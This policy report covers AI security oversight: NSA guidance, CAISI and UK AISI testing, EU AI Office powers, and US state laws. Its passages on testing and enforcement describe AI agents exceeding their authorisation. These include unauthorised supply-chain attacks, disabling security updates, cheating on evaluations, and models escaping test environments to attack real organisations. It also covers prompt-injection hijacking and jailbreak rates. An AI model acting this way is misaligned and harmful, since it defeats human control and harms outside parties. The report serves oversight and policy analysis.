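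The agencies conclude that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this would rule out much of what companies now buy agents to do. The guidance also covers harm that involves no attacker, such as when an agent told to keep a system running disables security updates to avoid restarts. The press release (NSA, 2026) lists this kind of behaviour, along with deception, among the main risks.

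On 20 May the centre published its own sheet on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), according to its announcement (NSA, 2026). Anthropic released MCP in 2024 as a standard way to connect models to outside data and tools. The NSA's sheet, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), calls it the de facto standard for AI-driven services. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* reports that the NSA lists weaknesses including poor access controls, inadequate human approval steps and patchy records of what agents have done. It adds that the protocol cannot enforce users' consent itself, so each company that builds on it must.

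The October 2026 practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, including the leading AI companies. The agencies advise these organisations to give agents single-use computing environments, let them reach only approved parts of the network, and assume that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Developers should also notify the government of incidents and keep a way to stop an agent quickly.

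The definition of a control incident excludes cases where an adversary instructed the agent. If a hidden instruction makes an agent attack a network, the agencies regard the act as instructed and its primary cause as ordinary hostile activity. The practices therefore mostly address models that misbehave on their own. Within two and a half years, the centre had moved from advising users of other companies' models to advising the makers of the most capable ones.

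### The guidance on theft by foreign states

In December 2025, Congress ordered the NSA to publish guidance on protecting AI from theft by hostile states. No public document identified as this guidance seems to have appeared by mid-November 2026. There is none in the NSA's *News & Highlights* from 10 September to 17 November, or among the cybersecurity announcements in its *Press Releases & Statements* from June to early September.

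These lists are weak evidence, however, because the September advisory on distillation is missing from both. The NSA also keeps some guidance behind a login that requires a military access card, and the Director may have issued this guidance in classified form.

The distillation advisory is the closest public substitute. It names foreign companies, says the Chinese government was probably aware of what they were doing, and recommends defences. But it covers only one method of copying, and neither its summary nor its account of the companies mentions the statutory duty. Congress also asked for a much broader analysis of which parts of the AI supply chain would most help a hostile state. A developer that wants to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing its weights still has to piece together guidance from several documents, the most detailed of which is from 2024.

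### One recommendation in four settings

Two-person control over model weights is an example of a recommendation whose force depends largely on who receives it. The control is easy to describe but somewhat inconvenient in practice, since an engineer who needs the weights at night has to wake a colleague.

Suppose first that a military intelligence unit runs a model on a classified network. This is a national security system, so the Committee on National Security Systems, a body of officials from across the government, can require two-person control on all such systems. The White House text of Executive Order 14409 gave the committee 30 days to take "appropriate and expeditious action" to defend them. In an emergency, the NSA Director could order the change. Nothing public shows that either has required two-person control. If either did, the unit's commander would have to comply whether or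 not he thought it worthwhile.

The committee's rules do not apply to a civilian agency that runs a model to look for fraudulent benefit claims, but CISA can require the same two-person control through a binding operational directive, backed by the Office of Management and Budget. The directive would achieve less if the agency rents its model over the internet, as many organisations do. The weights are then on the supplier's servers, so the agency would have to ask for two-person control in its contract with the supplier.

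A company that builds targeting software for the Air Force would also be bound by the recommendation through its contract. The NSA sheet places no duty on the company, but the contract can require two-person control directly or require compliance with a standard that includes it. The Defense Department's usual cybersecurity clause already works this way. It requires suppliers that hold certain sensitive information to follow NIST SP 800-171, a publication that does not bind private companies by itself.

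A supplier that breaks such a clause can lose the contract. If it falsely claimed to comply, it may also face a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, the federal law against defrauding the government. The obligation usually covers only the supplier's work for the military, so the same company could protect the weights of its commercial products with just a single password.

For an AI company with no government customers, two-person control remains advice. Its managers may decide against it because it would slow down researchers who load the weights many times a day, and neither the NSA nor CISA can overrule them. Executive Order 14409 keeps to this division. It told CISA to make security tools easier to get for private bodies such as rural hospitals and community banks.

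A leading AI developer could easily have the most to lose, since its model weights may be worth far more to a foreign state than a fraud-detection model. Yet the government can require protection for the fraud-detection model and can only recommend it for the developer's weights.

### How advice hardens

Customers can make advice compulsory for their suppliers without government help. The 2024 sheet tells organisations to consider security when they write contracts for AI products. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* reports that a later document on supply chains tells buyers to require an "AI Bill of Materials", an inventory of the components in an AI system. If a large bank makes this a condition of purchase, its suppliers must produce one or lose the sale. Suppliers that produce one can also show it to their other customers.

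This works best when the buyer is large and the supplier is small. A hospital that wants a leading model has only a few developers to choose from and will probably accept their standard terms.

Technical standards make it easier to turn security guidance into binding requirements. The National Law Review reports that NIST is developing "control overlays" for AI, which adapt its existing catalogue of security measures to AI systems. Contracts and agency policies already refer to that catalogue, so a purchasing officer can more easily require a measure from an overlay than one recommended in an NSA information sheet, where the wording may be qualified with "as feasible" or "where possible".

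Insurers could use their application forms to press companies to follow the guidance. A company seeking cover against hacking typically answers questions about its security, and the insurer uses the answers to set the price or refuse cover. If insurers asked whether AI agents have access to payment systems, a company that had ignored the guidance on agents might pay more. A false answer could give the insurer grounds to reject a claim. In the trade press, Insurance Business' *Five Eyes warning* told readers that the April 2026 guidance bears on the risks of the organisations they insure, but there is no public sign that insurers have written the NSA's AI guidance into their policies.

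Guidance can also gain force through the courts, though more slowly. A company may have to pay damages if it causes harm by taking less care than a reasonable company would have. Suppose thieves steal medical records through an AI agent that had access to every file in a hospital. The patients' lawyers could cite the guidance against giving agents broad access to argue that the hospital had ample warning. The guidance would not settle the case, but it would make it harder for the hospital to argue that nobody could have foreseen the theft.

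The hospital might still be liable even if its competitors were equally careless. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a well-known American case from 1932, a court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court decided that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

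A company sued over AI security would have good defences. It could argue that its case was an exception, since the 2024 sheet says its practices may not suit every environment, and no court seems yet to have treated the centre's guidance as a standard of care. Lawyers are nevertheless preparing clients for possible trouble. Alston & Bird's *NSA, CISA, FBI, and International Partners Issue Joint Guidance* (2025), a law firm's note on the data security sheet, advised companies to audit their existing AI projects and update their incident response plans. A company that would have ignored the NSA may still follow this advice from its lawyers.

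### Whether anyone follows the guidance

No one appears to have published figures on how many organisations follow the centre's AI guidance. The documents do not require anyone to report back, and companies seldom describe their defences in detail, partly because doing so would help attackers. Compliance with much of the guidance is also hard to measure because of how it is worded. An inspector could check whether a company has two-person control over its model weights, but would struggle to judge whether it has isolated them "aggressively", as the 2024 sheet recommends.

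The indirect evidence is discouraging but limited. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the NSA has warned that the Model Context Protocol has spread faster than the safeguards for it. This suggests that many companies connected agents to their systems before securing the connections. The warning does not show that they ignored the centre's advice on the protocol, because both appeared in the same document. The distillation advisory shows that copiers got past developers' defences, but it does not report which defences each developer had.

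Better evidence is most likely to come from federal agencies. If CISA made a recommendation compulsory for them, it could require them to report whether they had complied, and their reports would show at least whether the advice is practical. For private companies, the best evidence might come from insurers, who can compare the security of the firms they cover with the claims those firms later make.

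## Civilian AI institutes that test models

Someone has to measure what a model can do before anyone can decide how closely to guard it or how urgently to warn hospitals about it. In the United States and Britain, civilian AI institutes do much of this work and develop better ways of testing models. They are government bodies outside the intelligence services. The American one is CAISI, and the British one is the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Neither can order a company to hand over a model, but both have tested leading developers' models before public release.

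### How a voluntary test works

After agreeing terms with the institute, the company gives testers access to a model, often in a version that customers never get. According to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed. A chatbot that refuses to write malware may still be able to write it, so a tester who sees only refusals learns little about that ability. Testing a model with fewer or no safeguards shows what someone could do with it after stealing its weights or getting past its restrictions.

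AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in this way before its release, with the filters that normally block hacking switched off. Other language models simulated the outside world, so nothing GPT-6 Astra did could reach a real target. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model was asked only to complete a hacking exercise but went beyond it more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Its unauthorised acts included supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that the intended target relies on.

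A company gets expert help in return. Few AI developers employ people who know how to make a nerve agent, and even fewer have staff cleared to read secret assessments of who is trying to make one. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments, and specialists from other agencies can take part, giving feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) credits the institute with helping companies find and fix vulnerabilities before their systems are widely used.

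Developers also have political reasons to cooperate. A developer that has let the government test its model can cite the testing when customers or politicians ask whether the model is safe, and it has a better argument against compulsory testing. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, so the company presumably sees some benefit in the tests.

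The arrangement's weakness is that the company can stop cooperating. NIST's announcement of CAISI's latest agreements mentions no minimum testing period and no duty to delay a release if the results are bad. An institute that embarrasses a developer may also have a harder time getting access to the developer's next model, which gives testers a reason to soften their findings. There is no public evidence that either institute has done so, but outsiders would have trouble detecting it.

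Calling an agreement "voluntary" can also overstate how free a company feels. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) argues that developers probably went along with the White House's separate review of powerful models because resisting would have been worse for them. She was not writing about CAISI's agreements, but a company that is afraid of the White House also has a reason to stay on good terms with the government's testers.

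### CAISI's job and its change of name

Under President Biden, the Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute by its own decision rather than under a statute like section 6504, so a new Commerce Secretary could change it without asking Congress. Howard Lutnick did so on 3 June 2025, renaming it CAISI and dropping "safety" from the title. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*.

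CAISI's tasks include writing guidelines, helping industry develop voluntary standards, and making agreements with AI developers. It also works with the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and others on evaluations. The US Department of Commerce also wants CAISI to represent American interests abroad and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This task is unusual for a testing body, and it gives CAISI some interest in finding that American models are safe.

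The testing changed less than the rhetoric. The institute had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI kept these agreements but renegotiated them to fit the new administration's priorities. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

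CAISI tests models on $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News. It has also lost staff. It can't test everything on that budget, and it depends heavily on specialists borrowed from other agencies and on access that companies provide.

Some of CAISI's work is on methods. It has agreed with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying, to support evaluations when the government chooses models for USAi, a shared AI service for federal agencies. This could give CAISI's results some influence over developers that want to sell to the government, even though CAISI cannot penalise anyone.

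### CAISI's test of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025 NIST published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI compared three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and others it had built privately with universities and federal agencies.

One set of tests measured how easily an attacker could hijack an AI agent with hidden instructions, an attack that guidance from the NSA and its partners warns about. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than the leading American models to follow the hostile instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords. When testers used a common trick for getting round a model's rules,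 R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The hijacking result matters more in practice. Anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it to stop refusing, so a high refusal rate would not have stopped a determined criminal for long. But the victim of a hijacked agent is usually an honest user who did not know that the email contained instructions. A business could use the hijacking result when choosing a model for its office assistant.

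CAISI also compared the models' abilities and found that the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. In 2026 AISI found that two newer Chinese models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before them, a shorter lag than the six to ten months seen through most of 2025.

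Readers have reason to treat the evaluation with some caution. The Trump administration had told CAISI to study Chinese models, and the results suited a government that wanted people to buy American. CAISI also chose which American models to compare. But DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so anyone can repeat the tests that used public benchmarks, which is a much better safeguard against bias than trusting the testers.

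### What happened to CAISI in 2026

In April the government hired a new director for CAISI and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting director. Around the time of the firing, Lutnick invited Sean Cairncross, the White House's National Cyber Director, and Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, to help manage CAISI, according to a Commerce Department official whose account Reuters relayed from The Information.

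On 5 May CAISI announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but it took the announcement down three days later. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) reports that the Washington Post attributed the removal to "sensitivity" at the White House, and that Commerce officials and national security aides were then fighting over which agency should review new models. The removal did not by itself cancel the agreements, and nothing in Uren's account suggests that the companies withdrew.

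President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, assigning the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to design a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the new assessments may build on CAISI's existing evaluations. But some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

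A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of advanced models. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) says the Journal's report relied on several people familiar with the matter. Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's report names Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction.

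On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios about the reports. In the letter, Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), he called the NSA's expertise "world-class" and said he wanted the agency to work with CAISI. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", arguing that open results help other researchers. He also cited CAISI's work on DeepSeek as a warning that businesses could use when choosing a model.

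No official document containing the instruction seems to be public, but CAISI's later conduct fits the reports. In November the Associated Press found that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and the White House did not answer specific questions about it. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally.

The halt has been only partial. In late July AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. CAISI also signed the October guidance on AI agents. The White House may have been concerned mainly about reports on what American models can do, or it may have minded this report less because it appeared on a British website. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in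 July that NIST had launched a separate platform for grading AI models in selected areas.

People who follow CAISI disagree about the move towards the White House. Critics told the AP that White House officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought the centre could gain influence and perhaps money. Both could happen, since a centre closer to the President might have more say in decisions but less freedom to publish its findings.

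### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government founded its institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. Ministers created it by an ordinary decision, without an act of Parliament, and could reshape it the same way. In this respect its position is similar to CAISI's.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's Technology Secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said that it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its publications since then only partly match this description. They include work on fraud and on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, but also on whether chatbots misinform voters and how the wording of a question affects how much a model flatters the user.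 The institute has also kept a good deal of its safety research. In February 2026 its Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend, announced a first group of 60 projects.

AISI is much larger than CAISI. The AP's comparison puts AISI's budget at roughly $80 million a year. It had over 30 researchers by May 2024, and in December 2025 the British government described its testing team as the biggest in any government-backed AI body. AISI reported in its review of two years of testing that it had by then studied more than 30 advanced systems. That number can't be compared with CAISI's 40 evaluations, because one model may go through several evaluations.

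AISI's access also depends on agreements with companies. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and it signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025. It announced a partnership with Microsoft on 5 May 2026, the same day CAISI announced its own. CAISI later removed its announcement, but AISI's was still on its website months afterwards.

The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the subjects the institute tests: hacking, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards, and influence on people. Much of this has little to do with protecting an AI system from attackers. For example, a study of how well a chatbot changes people's political views would fit poorly at the NSA's centre, whose statute is about subversion and theft.

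AISI publishes its findings and many of its tools, and it reports problems that make its results harder to interpret. In July 2026 it disclosed that models had cheated in all its evaluations of hacking ability. If a model reaches the answer by a shortcut that the testers overlooked, its score may be a poor measure of its skill.

### The Zero Energy test

A cyber range is a simulated computer network where testers can watch a model attempt a whole attack, from first access to final goal. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an AISI range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models had completed the hardest of these.

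Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The network has separate Windows account systems for general business, management and research. Its defences include encrypted or digitally signed internal traffic and automated protection on individual machines. Unlike on the earlier range, the builders did not deliberately leave a way in.

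Each model started on a computer connected to the network, with no password for the company's accounts. It had to obtain the stored, scrambled form of the chief administrator's password for the research systems, which would give it control of those systems. AISI gave the models this goal but no instructions for reaching it. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

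EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated equipment fault stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have had the same tool. Nobody was watching the network, whereas a real company's security staff might have noticed an intruder during 15 hours of activity. The machines lacked the most recent security updates, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it worked badly in the simulation.

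AISI also made a mistake in configuring a router, which let the models make their traffic appear to come from inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had intended to test whether the models could manage this first stage of the attack, but the mistake prevented that. It doesn't explain the whole result, however, because the models still had to defeat the protected systems, which AISI reports took original security research.

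The range also differed from most companies' networks in ways whose effect is harder to judge. It was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now use cloud services to manage accounts. A real network would have more defences of some kinds, but also old equipment and careless employees for an attacker to exploit. The result is strong evidence that these models can break into a well-built network that nobody is actively defending, but much weaker evidence about how they would do against alert defenders.

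Readers can make these judgements because AISI published the test conditions along with the scores. If a government had announced only that two models were dangerously good at hacking, a hospital's security manager could not have told whether the finding applied to the hospital. Publication also helps criminals identify which models are worth trying to get, but the public account describes the outcome and the general approach, which is much less than someone would need to repeat the work.

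Testing can itself do harm. Earlier in 2026, during a routine hacking evaluation, AI agents under AISI's control took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. An institute that receives models with their safeguards removed has to contain them as carefully as the developer does, and AISI did not do so in this case. The institute disclosed the incident, changed its security arrangements, and in October published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack.

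### The NSA's centre and the two institutes compared

The AI Security Center has the strongest legal basis of the three, and the British institute has published the most about what models can do.

| | NSA's AI Security Center | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal basis** | Section 6504 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for 2025, amended in December 2025 | Decisions by the Commerce Secretary | Government decision in 2023, without an act of Parliament |
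| **Named functions** | Write guidance against counter-AI techniques and theft by foreign states; promote secure adoption of AI | Develop guidelines and voluntary standards; make agreements with developers; evaluate models; represent US interests abroad | Give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI |
| **Subject matter** | Mainly attacks on AI systems; recently also agents that misbehave unprompted | Models' possible contribution to hacking and to biological and chemical weapons; security of Chinese models | Hacking, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards, influence on people |
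| **Source of access to models** | Companies' consent | Companies' consent, or published weights | Companies' consent, or published weights |
| **Publication** | Public guidance; may also issue classified guidance | Public assessments until June 2026, since then reportedly halted with at least one exception; still co-signs guidance | Frequent public results, methods and tools, including a report on its own testing incident |
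| **Overseer** | NSA Director; intelligence committees of Congress | Commerce Department, through NIST; reportedly also the White House, informally | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose ministers answer to Parliament |

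## What regulators can do that a security centre cannot

The AI Security Center, CAISI and the British institute all depend on companies' consent, while a regulator does not. But people use "regulation" loosely, sometimes for any government request that a company would rather refuse. Five questions help to decide whether a government act is regulation.

### A test for regulation

A government action is regulation if it puts a duty on a private party, a law authorises the government to impose that duty, and the government penalises a refusal. Two further questions, about fairness, are whether the government has stated the standard the company must meet and whether the company can contest the decision before somebody independent.

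A ministry that could lawfully ban any AI model scoring above a secret threshold, with no appeal, would be regulating just as much as one that published the threshold and let companies go to court. It would be regulating unfairly, because companies could not know in advance how to comply. If the definition of regulation required a published standard, an agency could avoid being called a regulator by keeping its rules secret.

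An act is not regulation if it lacks a duty, a legal basis or a penalty. The NSA Director's emergency directives bind only federal agencies, and neither the NSA's advice nor its decisions about models under Executive Order 14409 put a duty on a company. A supplier to the Air Force accepts security duties in return for payment, and can avoid them by not bidding.

Informal pressure is harder to classify. If an official hints that a developer will have trouble getting building permits unless it delays a model, the developer faces a real consequence, but no law supports the demand. This is coercion, and it leaves the developer worse off than regulation would, because there is no formal decision to challenge. Losing a benefit can also work as a penalty. A company that declines the NSA's threat briefings loses only the briefings, which is reasonable. If it also lost its export licences, accepting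 the briefings would no longer be voluntary in practice.

### The EU AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers' duties under the Act had already applied for a year. For models on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts only in August 2027, as PPC Land reported in *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

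Developers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", have extra duties. *Article 55*, in Mishcon de Reya's online edition of the Act, requires them to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based. An American developer with no government customers may treat the NSA's advice on guarding weights as optional, but it has a legal duty to protect those weights if it sells the model in Europe.

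The duty does not specify two-person control or any other measure, so the company and the Office could disagree about what is adequate. Developers may use a code of practice to show that they comply. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, is more specific about security than the Act, but signing it is voluntary.

The European Commission has broad powers to check compliance. Under *Article 91*, it can request documents, but it must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for misleading answers. *Article 92* allows the Office to test the model if the documents are not enough or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what access a developer may have to give, including access to the model weights, the source code and the computers that host the model, and every level of access that employees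 have. CAISI, by contrast, gets models with their safeguards removed only when developers agree.

The Commission may require a developer to switch off logs of the testers' activity where necessary to keep the evaluation confidential. This makes the security duty harder to meet, because without those logs a developer would struggle to notice an intruder using a tester's stolen password. Any copy of the weights held outside the company would also give thieves a second target. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, called for changes to the draft rules to protect "model integrity and security" in its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026). The final rules require outside experts to maintain security protocols but do not list what these must contain. The Office could avoid much of the risk by testing on the developer's own machines.

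A regulator can also restrict sales. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request that a developer limit a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine a developer that refuses. In urgent cases it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, on preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act.

The Act allows the Office to restrict an AI model's access to the European market. Lucilla Sioli, the Office's director, said it could do so "in extreme cases", according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. Some lawyers doubt this, including Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, who told MLex (2026) that the Office has no such power. He added, more plausibly, that a restriction might not matter if the model stayed available on the internet. Once a developer has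 published a model's weights, an order to withdraw it does not remove the copies that people have already downloaded.

Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must first find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission can fine a developer for answering a request for information poorly or blocking a test of its model, even if the model turns out to be harmless. According to The Next Web, Anthropic agreed in June 2026 to share its Mythos model with the EU, which had been asking for months. A developer that refused a formal request for access today would risk a fine.

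Capacity may limit the Office more than the law does. Most of its staff work on other subjects, as Agence Europe reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

### How a developer can defend itself

Before it fines a developer, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The developer receives the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets blacked out. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the rest of the file without redactions, but may not pass the contents to their client. The Commission generally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each step in an investigation restarts this period, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years.

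A developer can then go to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Court can also review the Commission's other decisions under the Act, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* records. These protections are weaker in an emergency, because the 21-day reply applies to findings that may lead to a fine, and an urgent order could take a model off the market before the developer has replied.

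The AI Office therefore meets all five parts of the test, although "adequate" is a vague standard for fining a company a billion euros. By contrast, companies have not needed a right to appeal the AI Security Center's guidance, because the guidance does not deprive them of anything.

### The escaped agents and the research exemption

The Office's first major case may depend on whether the Act applies. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

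Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One subject was whether developers run models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

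On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal proceedings could lead to a fine, and the Commission would have to close them if it found no grounds for one.

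The legal difficulty is that the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market or into service. However, this exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The companies' case is that these were tests and OpenAI's models were unreleased. Real-world testing seems to mean planned trials outside the laboratory, and nobody planned a trial on Hugging Face.

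The European Commission told MLex that a developer's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives this some support, explaining that building a model into the developer's own working system can count as placing it on the market. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but not for models with systemic risk. But a test is not obviously a working system. The Act also defines putting a system into service for one's own use as use "in the Union", which would be hard to apply to a test on American servers.

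A separate exemption covers models built solely for scientific research. It would probably not help either company, because a developer that intends to sell a model also has a commercial purpose. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the exemption applies only to models that a developer trains and uses internally for research alone.

The Commission's best route may be the duty to assess risks. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its sale, and the European Commission's *Recital 114* expects developers to evaluate a model before its first release. If a company later sold a model that had escaped, the Commission could ask whether the company's earlier precautions were good enough. This route would work less well for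 a model that never went on sale. Timing could also be a problem, since OpenAI disclosed its breach before the Office had any power to fine.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said the Commission's plan to judge each incident separately was "not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act would need updating if the exemption did cover agents that escape. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk non-profit, argued that the Act cannot leave "a regulatory black hole" when an agent starts operating in the real world. Uuk makes a good case for what the law should achieve, but the companies are entitled to know what it required when they ran the tests. An AI Security Center bulletin about escaped agents doesn't raise this problem, because developers can follow its advice without knowing whether it legally covers their tests.

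### The exclusion for national security

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a government or a private contractor. It also does not affect EU members' powers over national security. An intelligence service that uses an AI system to analyse intercepted messages therefore does not answer to the AI Office for it.

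The exclusion exists partly because the EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* adds that public international law is the more suitable framework for military AI. The exclusion covers only systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, so if a company sells the same system to an army and to insurers, the Act still applies to the insurers' version. The exclusion also refers to AI systems, while the cybersecurity duty in Article 55 concerns general-purpose models, so a developer that supplies its main commercial model to a defence ministry would still have to protect the weights.

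The boundary between national security and public safety is unclear in ordinary security work. A police force using AI to look for a terrorist in a crowd could be doing either. *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that the Act's national security exclusion conflicts with earlier EU case law and that the two kinds of security are hard to separate. A future court ruling could narrow the exclusion.

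### Three American state laws

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Office, but three states have passed laws for the largest developers. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier model developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework. The framework must cover how they protect unreleased model weights from theft or tampering. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for breaches of a developer's own framework. Developers write much of the standard they have to meet, so they can lower their risk of a violation by promising less.

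California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers the theft of a model's weights only if the theft results in death or injury. This is a large gap for security purposes, because a foreign state could steal a developer's best model without the developer having any duty to report it under SB 53.

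Federal advice could also become binding through California, which can accept a federal reporting standard, including a guidance document, in place of its own. A developer that chose to follow such a document would then break state law by failing to meet it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets the same revenue threshold and also requires a published framework, but allows only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) from The Paypers, a trade news site. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

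Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could find that a company had not kept its security promises before a thief took advantage of the failure.

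These laws are regulation, since they impose duties on private companies and penalise breaches, but they are much milder than the EU's. A $1 million fine is trivial for a developer with revenue of $50 billion, whereas an EU fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion. SB 53 also gives California no power to test a model or keep it off the market. Developers can at least contest its penalties easily, because the attorney general has to bring a civil case and persuade a court.

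### A theft of model weights

Suppose a foreign intelligence service plans to steal the weights of an American developer's best model using the password of an engineer it has bribed. The developer has billions in revenue, sells the model in Europe and all three states, and has no government customers.

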